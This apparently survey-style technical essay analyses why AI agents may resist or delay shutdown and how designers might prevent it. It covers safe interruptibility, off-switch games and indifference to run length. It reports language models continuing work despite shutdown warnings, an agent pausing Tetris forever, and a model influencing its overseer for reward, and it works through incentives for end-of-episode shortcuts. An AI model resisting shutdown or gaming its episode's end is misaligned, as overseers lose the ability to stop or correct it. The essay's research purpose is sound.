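| Hide a random limit | The agent gets used to one length | The agent has to hedge, so its pace is rarely right |
| Treat the ending as no part of the task | The agent has a reason to delay or hasten the end | The agent starts work that it can't finish |

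### The last step

The main argument for disclosure is that an agent can pace itself only if it knows how much time or budget it has left. For example, a countdown helped some language models close deals in time. Hiding a fixed limit may not keep it secret, because an agent with a memory can learn it by counting steps. A displayed limit is also easier for the designer to change and test.

The main argument against disclosure is that an agent near its end has less to lose. Suppose a cleaning robot can skip emptying its dust bag, which earns 1 extra point now but loses 3 points at the next step, when the filter clogs. On most steps, skipping loses 2 points overall. On the last step, the robot gains the extra point without the later penalty, and the owner is left with a clogged filter. The hopping robot's "photo finish" had the same cause.

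If the episode ends after the current step with probability h, skipping increases expected reward only when 1 > 3(1 − h), which means h must be above ⅔. If h is always 10%, the robot never skips. If the designer instead draws the episode length uniformly from 1 to 10 steps, h reaches ½ at step 9 and 1 at step 10. A robot that counts its steps then skips only at step 10, which it reaches in a tenth of episodes. If the robot can see the limit, it skips on the last step of every episode.

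Instead of hiding the limit, the designer could deduct the 3 points as soon as the robot skips. The robot would then have no reason to skip, even on a step that it knows is its last. This works only for bad consequences that the designer has thought of.

### A reason to postpone the end

An agent that earns nothing after termination has a reason to delay it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and its owner asks it to stop. It can comply and earn nothing more, or give up 0.5 points to keep working for another 10 steps. Ignoring discounting, complying is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The robot has this incentive even if it doesn't value its own survival.

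*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The incentive reverses when an agent loses points at each step. If the robot lost 1 point per step, it would give up as many as 10 points to be stopped at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent, with negative rewards everywhere except at shutdown. It is fairly safe but not very useful.

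Hiding the deadline from an agent doesn't remove its incentive to delay the end of the episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, and each step has a 10% chance of being the last. If the robot can lower that chance to 5%, its expected total rises from 10 to 20 points. Training can reward the action that lowers the chance even if the robot never sees a deadline.

In this example, treating the ending as outside the task removes the robot's incentive to continue. If the algorithm credits the robot with the 10 points it would have earned, complying is worth 10 points and continuing is worth 9.5. The robot then complies whenever continuing would lose it points.

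The example also assumes that the owner's request carries no information. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing could do harm. If the robot's objective counts that harm as a loss of 100 points, the robot should comply once it puts the chance of harm above 9.5%. The request gives the robot no such reason to comply if its objective leaves the harm out.

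*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) contains a theorem about how often trained agents would have a reason to avoid shutdown in a situation unlike any in their training. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice there, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. Shutting down is then no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. If all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, the agent is therefore at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it, and more likely to avoid it when there are many such states.

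Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because agents apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what agents will do, though it doesn't remove the incentive in the two-action example.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered later problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told the reason for the shutdown. The models'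 original task was to finish the problems, so the resistance may reflect unclear priorities more than self-preservation.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong ask how a person can interrupt an agent during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. So working outside averages 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer still wants it to go out.

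"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior, not as an event in its environment. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy the designer chose, such as standing still. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its own choices eventually become as good as those of the best agent that will never be interrupted again.

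Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms move their estimate for the last action towards different targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa isn't, because its estimates include the forced actions. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 points per step in one room, or 1 point per step by also using a second room. Without interruptions, these plans are worth 1.8 and 2 points. If an operator interrupts at least half of the visits to the second room, and each interruption removes that step's reward, the second plan is worth less than 1.75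 points. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the second room. It becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every state. An agent that is permanently shut down can't get to other states, so the result for these algorithms applies better to pauses than to permanent shutdowns. Interruptions also can't be completely reliable during learning, because completely reliable interruptions would stop the agent from exploring. One schedule in the proof caps the chance that pressing the button works at 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the cap is 86% after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million.

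Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, although no computer could run such an agent. They leave open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. This gap matters because PPO and GRPO, which train many of the agents described earlier, adjust the policy directly.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. A robot should accept such an interruption but prepare for it, for instance by not starting a long job at 1:55. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

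### When the person and the agent know different things

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a different reason for an agent to accept being switched off: it may be wrong about what the person wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose its action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting averages 0 and switching off gives 0, but waiting averages 5 because the person allows the action only when it is worth 10. If the agent already knew the value of its action, it would gain nothing by waiting.

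The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs for both of them:

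| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1 points, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages 2. This gives an overall average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

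Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to defer. Yet giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can reduce deference. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

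If the user can tell the assistant everything they know, there is a best plan in which the assistant never asks. Fully explaining why a deadline exists could likewise remove an agent's reason to check before continuing. But the proofs don't support secrecy in general, since a less informed assistant may also ask less. Always deferring is safe if the assistant can report everything it has observed. A few extra messages aren't enough, and in some games a single extra message makes the assistant defer much less.

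Garber and colleagues assume a single round, free human feedback and a shared payoff. Because the payoff is shared, bypassing the user is by definition good for the user. Bypassing the user becomes worrying when the payoff leaves out something the user cares about.

### Agents indifferent to when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that can know when they will stop without caring when that is. They have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preferring an option as always picking it, and lacking a preference as picking at random.

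In one of Thornley's examples, an agent whose only goal is paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. Resisting means giving up one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and allowing the shutdown is one paperclip better in both columns. The underlying principle is that an agent shouldn't sacrifice anything to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. If you like every flavor on a prize wheel equally, you won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. Thornley proves from this that the agent never resists when resisting requires such a sacrifice,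 and argues that resisting almost always requires one.

To make such agents useful, Thornley extends the rule so that the agent adds up its utility for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Agents built on earlier proposals by Armstrong and Holtman act as if shutdown will never come, so they invest even when they will almost certainly stop before the investment pays off.

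The same rule makes the agent reckless. Suppose honest work earns $1 and almost certainly lets the agent earn another $100, while theft earns $2 and almost certainly gets it shut down. Theft earns $1 more at either length, so the agent steals, even though the expected total is $100 for honest work and $3 for theft. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, but this wouldn't undo any lasting damage from the first theft.

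The theorem also doesn't apply if surviving after resistance would be evidence to the agent that it is more capable than it thought. In the table above, this could raise the late total for resisting from 2 to 10. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because surviving after a weak effort would be even better evidence of capability, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

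**Training results.** Thornley et al. first trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). An agent plays the same grid 32 times and earns less for a run length it has already chosen often. The designer shows the agent the time remaining but not its earlier choices, which it also can't remember, so it can vary the run length only by choosing at random.

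In new grids, agents trained with PPO scored 0.75 out of 1 for randomness in choosing between lengths, while ordinary agents scored 0. They also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% for ordinary agents. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.97 for randomness on simple multiple-choice versions of the task and always chose the best option for its chosen length.

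A further test measured how often the language model would influence a human overseer to gain more reward. An ordinarily trained model did so in 91% of 100 prompts, and the model trained to be indifferent did so in 47%. That is a large reduction, but the theory predicts that an indifferent agent will never accept a loss to avoid shutdown. A rate near one half looks more like a random choice between lengths, which the training rewarded. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of the extended rule to future work.

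Thorstad objects that making an agent indifferent to the length of its run lowers its performance, because the agent can often do more good in a longer run. Suppose pressing a button gives an agent time to reach a coin worth 100 points instead of one worth 2. An ordinary agent always presses it, while an indifferent agent presses it half the time and averages 51 points. Thorstad compares the indifferent agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

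Thornley answers that agents in the real world never choose between runs of fixed length. Every option leaves some chance of stopping at any time, so the agent would follow the extended rule instead of picking at random. This addresses the complaint about coin flips but not the one about lost value. The indifferent agent still won't accept a small loss for a much better chance of a long and useful run, and this same unwillingness keeps it from resisting shutdown.

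### Preferences, or how to avoid being stopped

An agent can also learn from being stopped. The self-driving car in Tennenholtz and colleagues' model estimates what annoys its passenger by observing when rides end. They describe this as learning the passenger's hidden preferences. But in the basic model, those estimates affect the car's choices only through the chance that the ride will end. Even if the estimates are accurate, the car avoids annoying the passenger only when doing so protects its reward.

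A car that values the passenger's comfort should drive differently from one that only avoids being stopped. Suppose the car has 20 points still to earn and the passenger's accumulated annoyance is 5. A lane change that adds one more unit of annoyance raises the chance of an immediate stop by 23 percentage points, which lowers the car's expected score by about 4.6 points. At an annoyance of 9, the same lane change raises the chance by only 3 percentage points and lowers the expected score by about 0.6. On the last step of the ride, it doesn't lower the score at all. The passenger minds the lane change equally in all three cases, so a car that values comfort should drive just as gently on the last step. A car that only avoids being stopped should become careless when the passenger is already furious or the ride is nearly over.

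Gentle driving on the last step could still be a habit. A better test is one where the passenger would be glad to stop early, such as when a friend is waiting by the road. A car that values the passenger's wishes should offer to stop, even though it loses the rest of its reward, while a car that is gentle only out of habit or to avoid being stopped should drive on.

The car can pass this test only if it has information that the passenger wants to get out, which stops alone don't provide. In this model, a stop counts as evidence of annoyance, so the car can't distinguish a passenger who gets out happily from an annoyed one. The designer would need other evidence, such as passengers' stated reasons for ending the ride.
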